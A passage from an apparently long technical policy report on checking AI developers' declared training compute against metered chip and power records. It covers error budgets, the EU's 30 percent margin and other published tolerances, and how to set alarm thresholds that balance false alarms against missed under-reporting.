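| Metered: other adjustments | 0.03 |
| **Combined (sigma)** | **0.09** |

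The squares add up to 0.0078, and the square root gives a sigma of 0.088. Simply adding the entries would have given 0.24. With this sigma, an honest developer's ratio would typically fall within about 9 percent above or below 1. This developer's ratio of 1.05 has a logarithm of 0.053, which is 0.6 sigma, so measurement error is enough to explain it.

Because the rule squares each entry, the largest has a disproportionate effect on sigma. Perfect counters would lower sigma only from 0.088 to 0.083, while an exact recomputation ratio would lower it to 0.073. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to check the developer's recomputation records than to pay for more accurate counters.

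The effect is much stronger when the regulator has to assume a utilisation. If any value between 20 and 60 percent is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation on that scale is ln 3 ÷ √12, or 0.32, and the other entries add little to the combined uncertainty.

| Evidence for utilisation (illustrative) | Sigma | Typical error in M/D |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | 0.09 | 1.09 times |
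| Assumed to be between 30 and 50 percent | 0.16 | 1.18 times |
| Assumed to be between 20 and 60 percent | 0.32 | 1.38 times |

These sigmas rest on the assumption that the errors are independent. Errors that affect both sides alike partly cancel in the ratio:

sigma² = s_D² + s_M² − 2ρ × s_D × s_M

Here s_D and s_M are the standard deviations of the declared and metered figures, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move together. A high correlation makes the ratio steadier without making either figure more accurate. In the extreme case the comparison is worthless. Suppose the regulator calculates M from the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the developer's own figure for model utilisation. Calculating model utilisation already involves dividing by the cluster's peak speed, and multiplying by it again undoes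 the division:

M = N × L × H × (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (N × H) = tokens × operations per token = D

If the metered figure M uses a utilisation calculated from the declared figure D, the number of chips and their speed cancel out, and M equals D however wrong D is. M can test the declaration only if its utilisation comes from another source, such as activity counters.

### What the paired estimates show

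Erben and colleagues compare the hardware and architecture methods for 23 models whose developers published enough detail for both, using a chart they credit to Epoch AI. They report an average difference of 1.4 times between the methods, "with a standard deviation of 0.68", and an R² of 0.897, which means that a line fitted to one method's estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other's.

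They don't say which method gives higher figures. They call hardware estimates a natural ceiling because chips record all the work they do, which might suggest that the hardware figures are larger. But when they use the average ratio of 1.4 in a calculation, they label the two figures only "lower" and "higher", which suggests that they divided the larger figure by the smaller each time. If so, the average would be above 1 even if neither method tended to give higher figures. The comparison therefore gives a regulator no grounds for scaling one method's figures up or down.

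The ± 0.68 is also hard to use directly. Two standard deviations above 1.4 is a plausible ratio of 2.8, but two below is 0.04, an implausible 25-fold disagreement in the other direction. The spread makes more sense in logarithms. If the 1.4 is one method's figure divided by the other's, and the logarithms follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.46. If it is instead the larger figure divided by the smaller, and neither method tends to give higher figures, the standard deviation is about 0.4. Both values are above the 0.32 that comes from guessing utilisation between 20 and 60 percent, so the 23 pairs probably contain other errors too.

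Two methods can have an R² near 0.9 and rank the models almost identically, yet still disagree by half on most of them, if the largest training run in the sample is thousands of times the size of the smallest. Some of the agreement may also come from shared inputs. If a developer calculated its published model utilisation figure from its token count, the hardware estimate would reproduce the architecture estimate.

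Erben and colleagues also write that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs. They take this from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which they date to 2022. In the full version, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30 percent utilisation for language models, but say they are uncertain which rate is best. That guess alone could produce a twofold gap. If the true utilisation were 60 percent, the estimate would be half the true total, and if it were 20 percent, the estimate would be 1.5 times the true total.

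Sevilla and Heim also co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the 23 pairs and the factor of two do not come from separate research groups. Both describe what analysts can work out from published information. A developer has its own token counts and chip logs, and the budget above suggests that its uncertainty should be several times smaller. Erben and colleagues cite the factor of two when they warn that a gap between a provider's two estimates is hard to attribute to fraud. That is true when the provider supplies only chip-hours and a typical utilisation, but a regulator can ask for better records.

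The ranges behind Epoch AI's own confidence labels are wider still. Its best label, "Confident", means a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of three. But the label also covers totals that developers reported directly, for which Epoch sees little room for error, so the best figures can be more precise than the label indicates.

### Averaging the two estimates leans low

When a provider reports both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, one number is needed to compare with the legal threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) in the main text of their study, but the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum) in its annex on measuring compute.

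For estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.13 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 1.07 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is the lowest of the three unless the estimates are equal, and the gap grows as the estimates move apart. The harmonic mean is 1.4 percent below the geometric mean when one estimate is 1.4 times the other, 6 percent below when one is twice the other, and 43 percent below when one is ten times the other.

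The choice between the geometric and harmonic mean can decide whether a model is over the threshold. Estimates of 0.75 × 10^25 and 1.35 × 10^25 have a geometric mean of 1.006 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and a harmonic mean of 0.964 × 10^25, just below it. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, however high the other is, so it gives most weight to the figure that an under-reporting provider would want the regulator to believe. The geometric mean treats an estimate of double the true value and one of half the true value as equal errors, and is the better choice for the reasons that favour logarithms.

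Erben and colleagues write that the geometric mean cuts the average difference from 1.4 times to about 1.18 times. The 1.18 figure is only the distance from the midpoint to either estimate. If both estimates rest on the same wrong token count, the average is wrong by the same factor.

### Power draw as a third check

Chips use electricity whenever they compute, and a meter on the power supply does not depend on the developer's software. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer chip-hours from the energy a training run used. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

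Epoch AI's method for estimating power draw can be reversed to estimate training compute from energy use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.38 kilowatts per H100. If a developer reported 40 gigawatt-hours for a run, that would be about 29 million chip-hours, or 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

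The last step depends on an assumed utilisation, so an estimate from energy is no more precise than one from chip-hours. The overheads add further error. Epoch uses a factor of 1.08, based on the efficiency Google reports for its data centres, and a factor of 1.23 for 2008 and earlier. Applying 1.08 to a data centre that ran at 1.23 would overstate the chip-hours by 14 percent. If the chips drew less than their rated power, the method would understate the chip-hours.

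Adding this third estimate would barely reduce sigma. If the counter-based figure has a standard deviation of 0.09 and the energy-based one 0.32, the best weighted average gives the energy figure about 7 percent of the weight. It is still worth collecting because it can fail independently of the other two. A bug in the developer's formula and a wrong setting in its monitoring software would not affect its electricity bill.

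*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared compute a power record would leave possible if a developer wanted to mislead the regulator. It expresses this as a share of what the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, so the record could not rule out undeclared work larger than the machine's whole capacity in that format. Under the tightest restrictions the paper considers, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the share fell to 0.059.

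These shares are of the machine's capacity, so they look smaller than they would as shares of declared compute. For a run that used 40 percent of that capacity, the width of 0.059 would be about 15 percent of the declared figure. That is comparable to the budget based on chip counters, but achieving it requires far more access than a power meter provides. The worst-case width would be almost three times the declared figure.

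Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really ran. They took their measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, so the numbers could differ on current hardware. Their 1.16 is an upper limit, and a real machine may achieve less, though they demonstrated at least 0.41 in experiments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using power meters in a similar supporting role. Verifiers would re-run samples of the declared work, then check that all the declared work adds up to the total implied by the meters. This check requires a reliable way to predict a workload's utilisation and power draw on a given cluster, which the report lists as an unsolved research problem. It expects security features built into the chips to eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

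## The tolerances published so far: 5 percent, 30 percent, twofold and tenfold

In the illustrative budget, measurement error typically put an honest developer's M/D within about 9 percent of 1. The published margins range from 5 percent to tenfold, largely because they apply to different things. None was set as a limit on the gap between chip logs and a declaration, so a regulator who used one as a tolerance for M/D would be applying it outside its original purpose.

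| Published figure | Source | What it is a margin on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Frontier Model Forum | The combined effect of shortcuts in a calculation |
| 30 percent | European Commission | The error that a provider believes its own estimate could have |
| Twofold | Erben and colleagues | Ordinary disagreement between hardware and architecture estimates |
| Tenfold | Erben and colleagues | The gap between a provider's own two estimates |

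### Five percent for shortcuts in the arithmetic

The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5 percent. Its examples are small operations that a developer might leave out of the architecture formula, such as rescaling numbers between layers or running the small network that assigns tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The 5 percent limit applies to the difference between a short calculation and a complete one that uses the same inputs. A developer who put half the true number of tokens into both calculations would meet the Forum's condition and still declare half the true compute.

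The condition is fairly strict, since the short formula's 6 percent shortfall for Llama 3.1 405B would fail it. The Commission instead considers the short formula safe when the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Llama 3.1 405B passes that test by a factor of more than ten million even with its longest training passages, so the test is unlikely to catch a 6 percent error in any large language model.

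### Thirty percent for the estimate as a whole

The European Commission's guidelines let a provider use any method to estimate training compute if, in the provider's "best judgement", the true total is within 30 percent of the reported figure. This margin covers every source of error, including wrong inputs.

The European Commission gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP as an example of a reported total. With a 30 percent margin, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission calculates the margin as 30 percent of the reported figure. If it were 30 percent of the true total instead, the true total could be as high as 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

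The words "best judgement" make this a test of what the provider believes. A provider that carefully estimated 2.3 × 10^25 and later discovered that the total was 3.5 × 10^25 would have met the test when it made the estimate. The law firm WilmerHale omits this qualification in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), writing that providers can use either of the usual methods "provided that accuracy falls within a 30% error margin", which makes the margin a hard limit.

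The Commission also does not say how often the true total should fall inside the margin (the confidence level). The table below shows three possible readings of the margin. The last column combines each reading with the metered-side errors from the earlier budget, which have a standard deviation of about 0.075.

| Reading of "within 30 percent" | Standard deviation of the declared figure | Honest estimates off by more than 30 percent | Sigma for M/D |
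|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, with every error inside it equally likely | 0.17 | None | 0.19 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.15 | 1 in 20 | 0.17 |
| One standard deviation | 0.30 | About 1 in 3 | 0.31 |

Reading 30 percent as a hard limit or as a 95 percent interval gives nearly the same standard deviation, so a regulator would lose little by not specifying which it means. If 30 percent is instead one standard deviation, a provider that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of up to 1.4 × 10^25 at the edge of the 95 percent interval, compared with 1.2 × 10^25 under the other two readings.

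The wording best fits a hard limit, but few careful estimators could rule out a larger error, so a 95 percent interval is the closest workable interpretation. Treating the 30 percent as one standard deviation is hard to reconcile with the text, because a provider that expected to miss the margin a third of the time could hardly claim that its estimate was accurate to within 30 percent.

Even the narrower readings give a sigma about twice that of the budget built on chip counters and good records. One reason is that the Commission wrote the margin partly for forecasts, explaining that providers may find precise estimates difficult, for example before training is complete. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training a developer has only an approximate number of parameters and a rough idea of the chips available. Two to six weeks before, small trial runs give it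 better figures, and when training ends it knows how much compute it used.

A regulator would normally compare a declaration with chip logs after training, when the developer no longer has to predict anything. The Commission does not narrow the margin at that stage, but it expects providers to document the uncertainties in their estimates. A developer that documented an uncertainty of 5 percent would have trouble citing the guidelines to explain a gap of 25 percent.

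For a provider that only guesses its utilisation, however, a 30 percent tolerance can be hard to meet. In the guidelines, the Commission estimates that a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilisation. That estimate is accurate to within 30 percent only if the true rate was between 35 and 65 percent. Erben and colleagues give a usual range that starts at 20 percent, and at that rate the true total would be 60 percent below the estimate.

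### How the 30 percent figure arose

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened on 22 April 2025, proposed presuming approximations valid if they changed the final result by less than 5 percent. The Commission's draft did not contain the 30 percent margin. Its rule closely resembles the Forum's, but the Forum counts the effect of all approximations together, and the draft did not specify whether to do so. A provider could have argued that six approximations were each acceptable because each lowered the total by 4 percent, even though together they lowered it by 22 percent.

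The consultation closed on 22 May, and the Commission showed a later version to the member states on 30 June. It published the final text on 18 July, according to its announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The final text dropped the 5 percent rule and added the 30 percent margin. The old figure covered deliberate shortcuts and the new one covers the whole error, so the two are not directly comparable.

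The guidelines do not explain why the Commission chose 30 percent over 20 or 50, but another change between the two versions may explain why it wanted a wide margin. The AI Office had proposed that providers estimate only their pre-training compute before the main run began. In the final version, they have to estimate cumulative compute before the main run, including compute for later fine-tuning and private synthetic data that they may not have planned in detail. The cumulative total is harder to forecast, and the Commission mentions the difficulty of estimating it when justifying the margin.

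Outside advice may also have played a part. Erben and colleagues were among the experts who advised the Commission while it was writing the guidelines. In their study, they note that both ways of estimating compute give approximations, since details such as chip drivers and compiler settings affect the count. They suggest that reporting standards include "an allowed margin of error" but do not propose a number.

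The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when enforcement, court rulings or technical change make it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them. In a July 2026 update, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose AI rules to 18 July 2026. That is exactly a year after the Commission published its guidelines, so the date is more likely a mistake than evidence of a new version.

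The Commission's early enforcement work has focused on safety and security measures. In late August 2026, weeks after its powers took effect, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about these measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to the news site Arab48 in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean any company has broken the rules, and Arab48 does not mention any questions about training compute.

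### Twofold and tenfold gaps between two estimates

The twofold and tenfold figures come from a study that Erben and colleagues, who are external experts, wrote for the Joint Research Centre. The Centre states that the study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and neither figure has legal force.

Erben and colleagues observe that the hardware and architecture estimates for one run can differ by a factor of two. They do not recommend that regulators accept every gap of that size.

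The tenfold figure is closer to a rule. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between a provider's own two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They don't derive the number, and it is generous. In the hardware formula, guessing utilisation from the wrong end of the usual range gives a threefold error, and using the peak speed for the wrong number format can double it. The combined sixfold error is still well inside the limit, and a provider with its own logs has little excuse for either mistake.

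A gap above tenfold can still have an innocent explanation if the two estimates cover different work, as they would for AlphaGo Zero if the architecture estimate left out the compute spent choosing moves. The regulator would therefore have to make both estimates cover the same work before drawing conclusions from the gap.

Erben and colleagues set no rule for gaps between twofold and tenfold. For further checks, they suggest asking the provider to justify each estimate in more detail and disclose the inputs. They would also treat a mismatch with other information from the provider as evidence of non-compliance. For example, if a provider's estimates differed by a factor of four, but its stated number of chips and training dates ruled out the lower one, a regulator could act on that contradiction even though the gap was below tenfold.

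Neither factor is easy to apply to M/D, because a dishonest provider can make its own two estimates agree. If the metered figure came from chip counters the provider could not alter, a gap well below tenfold would mean far more than the same gap between two of the provider's own calculations.

### What each figure would do to the legal threshold

Suppose a regulator questions a declaration only when M/D exceeds a tolerance t. A developer that declares just under the legal threshold T will avoid questions as long as M is no more than t × D, and because D is almost equal to T, M can be almost t × T. If the meter is accurate, this is also the largest run that the developer could declare as below the threshold without raising an alarm:

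effective threshold = t × T

The table applies this to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its last column shows how long a cluster of 16,384 H100s, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take to reach the effective threshold at 40 percent utilisation.

| Tolerance for M/D | Effective threshold | Time on 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (1.05) | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | 19 days |
| 30 percent (1.3) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 23 days |
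| Twofold (2) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 35 days |
| Tenfold (10) | 10^26 FLOP | 177 days |

If a developer declared Llama 3.1 405B as just under 10^25 FLOP, M/D would be about 4.1. A regulator using a twofold tolerance would question the declaration, but one using a tenfold tolerance would not. A tenfold tolerance would in effect raise the European threshold to 10^26, the level that Erben and colleagues recommend, but only for developers willing to declare a false total. A twofold tolerance would likewise raise the 10^26 threshold in American state laws to 2 × 10^26 for such developers.

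The effective threshold is how much compute a developer could use without being caught, but it does not change the legal duty. A provider that knows its model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot declare 9.9 × 10^24 and rely on the 30 percent margin, because the lower figure is not its best judgement. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the European Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the provider could already be in breach when the Commission finds out.

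The gap also matters above the threshold, because the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 when its provider argues that the model should not be classified. A provider that declared 1.1 × 10^25 for a true total of 1.4 × 10^25 would have an M/D of 1.27, which is within a 30 percent tolerance. Its declared excess over the threshold would be only a quarter of the true excess.

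The result also depends on how a provider combines two estimates into one declared total. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean in their annex. A provider with estimates of 0.54 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25, a gap just under tenfold, could therefore declare 0.98 × 10^25. It would be following the annex and staying within the tenfold limit, but its declared total would be below the threshold even if the higher estimate was correct.

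Margins can also compound. According to WilmerHale, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. That test compares two estimates, each of which can be off by 30 percent. If a company estimated its share at exactly a third, the true share could be as high as 62 percent, with the modification using 30 percent more compute than estimated and the original 30 percent less, or as low as 18 percent with the errors reversed.

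## False alarms and missed under-reporting

A regulator that knows sigma can set its own tolerance instead of borrowing one set for another purpose. It can decide how often it is willing to question an honest developer, derive the tolerance from that rate, and then calculate how often that tolerance would miss a false declaration.

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" come from radar. *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of Oppenheim and Verghese's MIT course notes (2010), defines a false alarm as announcing an aircraft that isn't there and a miss as failing to announce one that is. For training compute, a false alarm is an honest declaration whose gap from the metered figure exceeds the tolerance, and a miss is a declaration that is materially too low but whose gap stays within it. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest developers who are flagged, and the miss rate is the share of dishonest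 developers who are not. Neither is the probability that a flagged developer has cheated, which can be surprisingly low.

### The alarm rule

The regulator raises an alarm when

ln(M/D) > k × sigma

Here k is a number that the regulator chooses. The rule is the same as setting a tolerance of e^(k × sigma) for M/D.

Suppose that an honest developer's measurement errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and average out to zero on the logarithmic scale. The false-alarm rate then depends only on k:

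false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution below k. NIST's table *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* gives k as 1.645 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 2.326 for 1 percent and 3.090 for 0.1 percent.

With chip counters and good records, sigma in the illustrative budget was 0.09, which gives a tolerance of 1.16 at k = 1.645. The developer with an adjusted ratio of 1.05 passes easily. If it had lost its records of the abandoned branch and the evaluations, its ratio would have been 1.19, high enough to trigger an alarm.

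The test is one-sided because only a high ratio suggests under-reporting. A two-sided test with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate would need k = 1.96, because half of its false alarms would come from ratios low enough to suggest over-reporting. A very low ratio is still worth checking, because the logs may be missing some of the chips.

A developer who declares half the true total doubles M/D, which adds ln 2, or 0.693, to its logarithm. The rule catches this developer unless measurement error happens to cancel enough of the increase:

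detection rate = Φ(0.693 ÷ sigma − k)

At a sigma of 0.20, declaring half the true compute produces a gap of 3.47 sigma, and the alarm threshold is 1.645 sigma. The under-reporting goes undetected only if measurement error shrinks the gap by more than 1.82 sigma, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

No other rule based on the same ratio would catch more under-reporting at the same false-alarm rate. Oppenheim and Verghese work through the matching radar problem, in which a reading is either noise alone or noise plus a pulse of known strength. They show that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, comparing how likely the reading would be under each explanation catches the most aircraft. When the noise is normally distributed, this comparison amounts to checking whether the reading exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off for a given false-alarm rate does not depend on the strength of the pulse, so the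 regulator can use one tolerance without knowing how much a dishonest developer would leave out.

### What each level of uncertainty can catch

The table uses a 5 percent false-alarm rate throughout. The last column gives the largest share of its true total that a developer could declare and still face a 95 percent chance of an alarm.

| Sigma | Tolerated M/D | Chance of catching a halved declaration | Declared share caught 95 percent of the time |
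|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.18 | About 100 percent | 72 percent |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 97 percent | 52 percent |
| 0.35 | 1.78 | 63 percent | 32 percent |
| 0.50 | 2.28 | 40 percent | 19 percent |

At a sigma of 0.50, the rule misses most cases in which a developer declares half the compute it used. The regulator could be confident of noticing only if a developer hid at least four fifths of its compute.

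To catch 95 percent of halved declarations, the expected ratio must lie at least 1.645 sigma above the tolerance, which itself lies 1.645 sigma above zero:

sigma ≤ 0.693 ÷ (1.645 + 1.645) = 0.21

Chip counters meet this requirement comfortably, and so does an assumed utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, which gave a sigma of 0.16. An assumed range of 20 to 60 percent gave a sigma of 0.32, at which the rule would catch only about 70 percent of halved declarations. The maximum sigma falls to 0.17 if the regulator also wants a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

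The same formulas give the error rates that would result if a regulator used the published margins as tolerances. A 5 percent tolerance with a sigma of 0.09 would flag about 29 percent of honest developers. A 30 percent tolerance would flag fewer than 1 in 500 at that sigma, but about 1 in 5 at a sigma of 0.32. A twofold tolerance would catch half of the developers who declared half their compute, because their expected ratio equals the tolerance and errors in either direction are equally likely. This holds at any sigma, so better meters would not help.

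When sigma is small compared with the gap, the choice of false-alarm rate hardly matters. With a sigma of 0.10, the rule catches practically every developer that declares half the compute it used, whether the false-alarm rate is 5 percent or 1 percent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tests whether undeclared training can be detected from the electric current a chip draws, reports a similar result. Its main detector found all 188 training episodes whether the false-alarm level was set at 1 percent or 10 percent, and it raised no false alarms while the chip was only generating text. The choice would matter more to a regulator that had to guess utilisation, because sigma would be larger.

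### When few declarations are false

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, most alarms can be false if most developers are honest. Suppose a regulator receives 100 declarations, all with a sigma of 0.20, of which 97 are honest and 3 state half the true total. The table gives the average outcome for two choices of k.

| Outcome (illustrative) | k = 1.645 | k = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated M/D | 1.39 | 1.59 |
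| Honest declarations flagged, out of 97 | 4.85 | 0.96 |
| Halved declarations flagged, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.62 |
| Halved declarations missed | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 37 percent | 73 percent |

The bottom row follows from a general formula:

share of true alarms = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this formula, π is the share of declarations that are false, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot mistakes in medical physics calculations, applies the formula to the models' error reports. Its results come with the caveat that half of the calculations contained a planted error, usually a large one, so the formula works only if the models would do equally well on the rarer errors of ordinary practice. The 97 percent detection rate in the table likewise assumes that every dishonest developer declares half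 its total. A developer that declared three quarters would escape detection more often than not, because its expected ratio of 1.33 is below even the lower tolerance of 1.39.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common cheating is. At k = 1.645, it is 16 percent if 1 declaration in 100 is halved and 68 percent if 10 in 100 are. No regulator has figures on this, since none has yet compared declarations with chip logs. Oppenheim and Verghese say it is often unrealistic to assume that such base rates are known, and in those cases they recommend fixing the false-alarm rate and maximising detection. The regulator can then set its tolerance without guessing how many developers cheat, but it still needs a guess, or some experience, to decide how seriously to take an alarm.

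### What each mistake costs

Raising k from 1.645 to 2.33 in the example prevents about 3.9 false alarms but lets through 0.28 more declarations of half the true compute. The change is worth making only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, a section of an online probability textbook, shows how to decide whether to raise an alarm by comparing expected losses. In one example, a surveillance system puts the probability of an intruder at 5 percent, and missing an intruder is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and sounding the alarm has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the system should stay silent. It should sound the alarm only when the probability of an intruder exceeds 1 in 11. By the same reasoning, a regulator that considered failing to catch a developer that declared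 half its compute ten times as bad as a false alarm should question any declaration with more than about a 9 percent chance of being false.

The regulator can turn this into a tolerance in advance. Oppenheim and Verghese give a formula for the cut-off that minimises the expected cost, and for halved declarations it becomes

k = 0.693 ÷ (2 × sigma) + (sigma ÷ 0.693) × ln η

where η is the number of honest declarations times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the number of halved declarations times the cost of a miss. If misses and false alarms cost the same, η in the example is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. The table shows the resulting tolerance for three levels of uncertainty, still assuming 3 halved declarations in 100.

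| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Sigma 0.09 | Sigma 0.20 | Sigma 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.47 | 1.73 | 4.95 |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.16 |
| 100 times | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.94 |

When the evidence is good, regulators that disagree sharply about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm would still choose almost the same tolerance, but when it is poor, their choice depends almost entirely on that judgment. At a sigma of 0.50, a regulator that weighed the two mistakes equally would ignore almost any gap up to fivefold. One that considered a miss 100 times worse would question more than half of the honest developers, including some whose metered compute was below what they had declared.

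Every choice of k implies a view of how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the regulator never states it. At a sigma of 0.20 and with 3 halved declarations in 100, a 5 percent false-alarm rate minimises expected harm only if a miss does about 44 times as much harm as a false alarm. A 1 percent rate does so if a miss does about 4 times as much harm, so convention is a poor reason for choosing either rate.

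The formula has a serious weakness: it minimises costs against developers who halve their totals, so it doesn't account for smaller omissions. With a sigma of 0.09 and a tolerance of 1.43, a developer who declared three quarters of its true total would pass about four times in five. The 5 percent rule, with a tolerance of 1.16, would catch the same developer 94 percent of the time. A regulator could add a separate cost for each size of omission, but it would have to guess how often each size occurs. Fixing the false-alarm rate avoids this problem and has little downside when sigma is small, because flagging 5 percent of honest developers means sending five letters for every hundred honest declarations.

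The consequences also vary from case to case. Leaving a quarter of the compute out of a declaration can matter far more when the true total is just above a legal threshold than when it is well above it.

### An alarm that only prompts a question

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the regulator does next. A regulator that flagged 5 in 100 honest developers would do a lot of harm if each alarm led straight to a fine. If each alarm instead led to a letter asking for the recomputation records, both sides would spend some staff time, and the developer might have to disclose technical details it would rather keep private.

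*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of escalating responses to ambiguous findings under a treaty between states. The verifier would first ask for clarification and, if doubts remained, investigate the sites or activities in question more intensively than it could everywhere. It could then move to more intrusive inspections and, in extreme cases, demand that some or all of the chips be switched off while the investigation continues. The report points out that the expense of a focused investigation gives an honest party a reason to keep careful records.

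A ladder allows a lower k at the first step because later steps can clear the honest developers it flags. Suppose the regulator in the example asks questions at k = 1.645, and the follow-up clears 90 percent of the honest developers flagged and 10 percent of the dishonest ones. On average, the regulator accuses 2.61 developers who halved their totals and 0.49 who did not. A single test at k = 2.33 catches practically the same number of false declarations, 2.62, but wrongly accuses 0.96 honest developers. The two-step process therefore halves the wrongful accusations, but requires the regulator to send about eight letters.

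This works only if the follow-up brings in new evidence. If the regulator only rechecks its sums on the same logs, it won't discover that a counter reads 15 percent too high. A re-run of part of the training, the cloud company's invoices or the electricity record could reveal the error, because none of them depends on the counter.

The regulator can also require stronger evidence to take action than to ask questions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) calls this guarded rejection and illustrates it with speeding tickets. The limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. The police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so they need a reading about 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit, or roughly 107 km/h.

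A multiplier of 3.09 for a formal accusation gives a tolerance of 1.32 at a sigma of 0.09 and 1.86 at 0.20. Gaps between the first-question tolerance and this one would lead to questions, and larger gaps would lead to proceedings if the developer had no good answer. But the 99.9 percent in the radar example assumes that the police know nothing about drivers' speeds beforehand. If 3 in 100 declarations were half the true figure and sigma were 0.20, about 95 percent of the alarms at this multiplier would be true. The rule would also miss 35 percent of the halved declarations, so it suits an accusation but not a first question.

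OIML states that moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Only a smaller sigma or additional evidence reduces both.

### How far the assumptions hold

Errors in the logarithm of the ratio are plausibly close to normal, since many small multiplicative errors add up on that scale. Treating the ratio itself as normal would be a mistake when sigma is large. At a sigma of 0.35, it would put the tolerance at 1 + 1.645 × 0.35 = 1.58 instead of 1.78, and the rule would flag nearly 10 percent of honest developers instead of 5. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* gives a laboratory example in which the choice of distribution changes the verdict. The limit for a substance is 2 nanograms per gram, and a sample measures 3.3. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the laboratory needs a reading of 3.6 to reject the sample with 95 percent confidence, so the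 sample passes. If they are normal on the ordinary scale, it needs only about 3.2, so the sample fails.

The extremes of the distribution matter most because they trigger the alarm. Guessing utilisation within a fixed range produces fewer extreme errors than a normal distribution would. If utilisation were the only uncertainty and any value between 20 and 60 percent were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the 5 percent rule would flag only about 2.5 percent of honest developers. Software bugs produce more extreme errors. Suppose a bug left out a third of the operations in 1 honest declaration in 20. With a sigma of 0.09 for the other declarations, a rule meant to flag 1 percent of honest developers would flag about 6 percent.

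A planned false-alarm rate assumes that the regulator knows sigma, and a regulator that underestimates it will see far more false alarms than planned. If it believes that sigma is 0.10 when it is really 0.20, a nominal 5 percent rate becomes 21 percent, about 4 times as high, and a nominal 1 percent rate becomes 12 percent, about 12 times as high.

Researchers have seen the same pattern in identity verification systems. *A framework for improving the performance of verification algorithms* (2014) tested several ways of choosing an acceptance threshold from limited data. One common method admitted three to four times as many intruders as the target allowed, and it did worse as the target became stricter. The paper's own method did better, but in the worst case it still admitted 1.8 times as many as the target allowed.

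A verifier can instead set the tolerance from observed honest cases, without assuming a particular distribution. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to do this because no formula describes how its detection score behaves when there is no training. It simulated many power records without training and set the alarm at the score that only 1 percent of them exceeded. It notes that a real verifier would have to derive this threshold from its own data, such as power records known to contain no training.

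To estimate sigma, a regulator of training compute would need pairs of metered and honestly declared figures, but few models are large enough to supply them. With 23 pairs, the number of models for which Erben and colleagues could compare two public estimates, the regulator's estimate of sigma would typically be off by about 15 percent. In the base-rate example, that error alone means the share of alarms that are true at a tolerance of 1.39 could be anywhere from 28 to 53 percent, compared with the calculated 37 percent.

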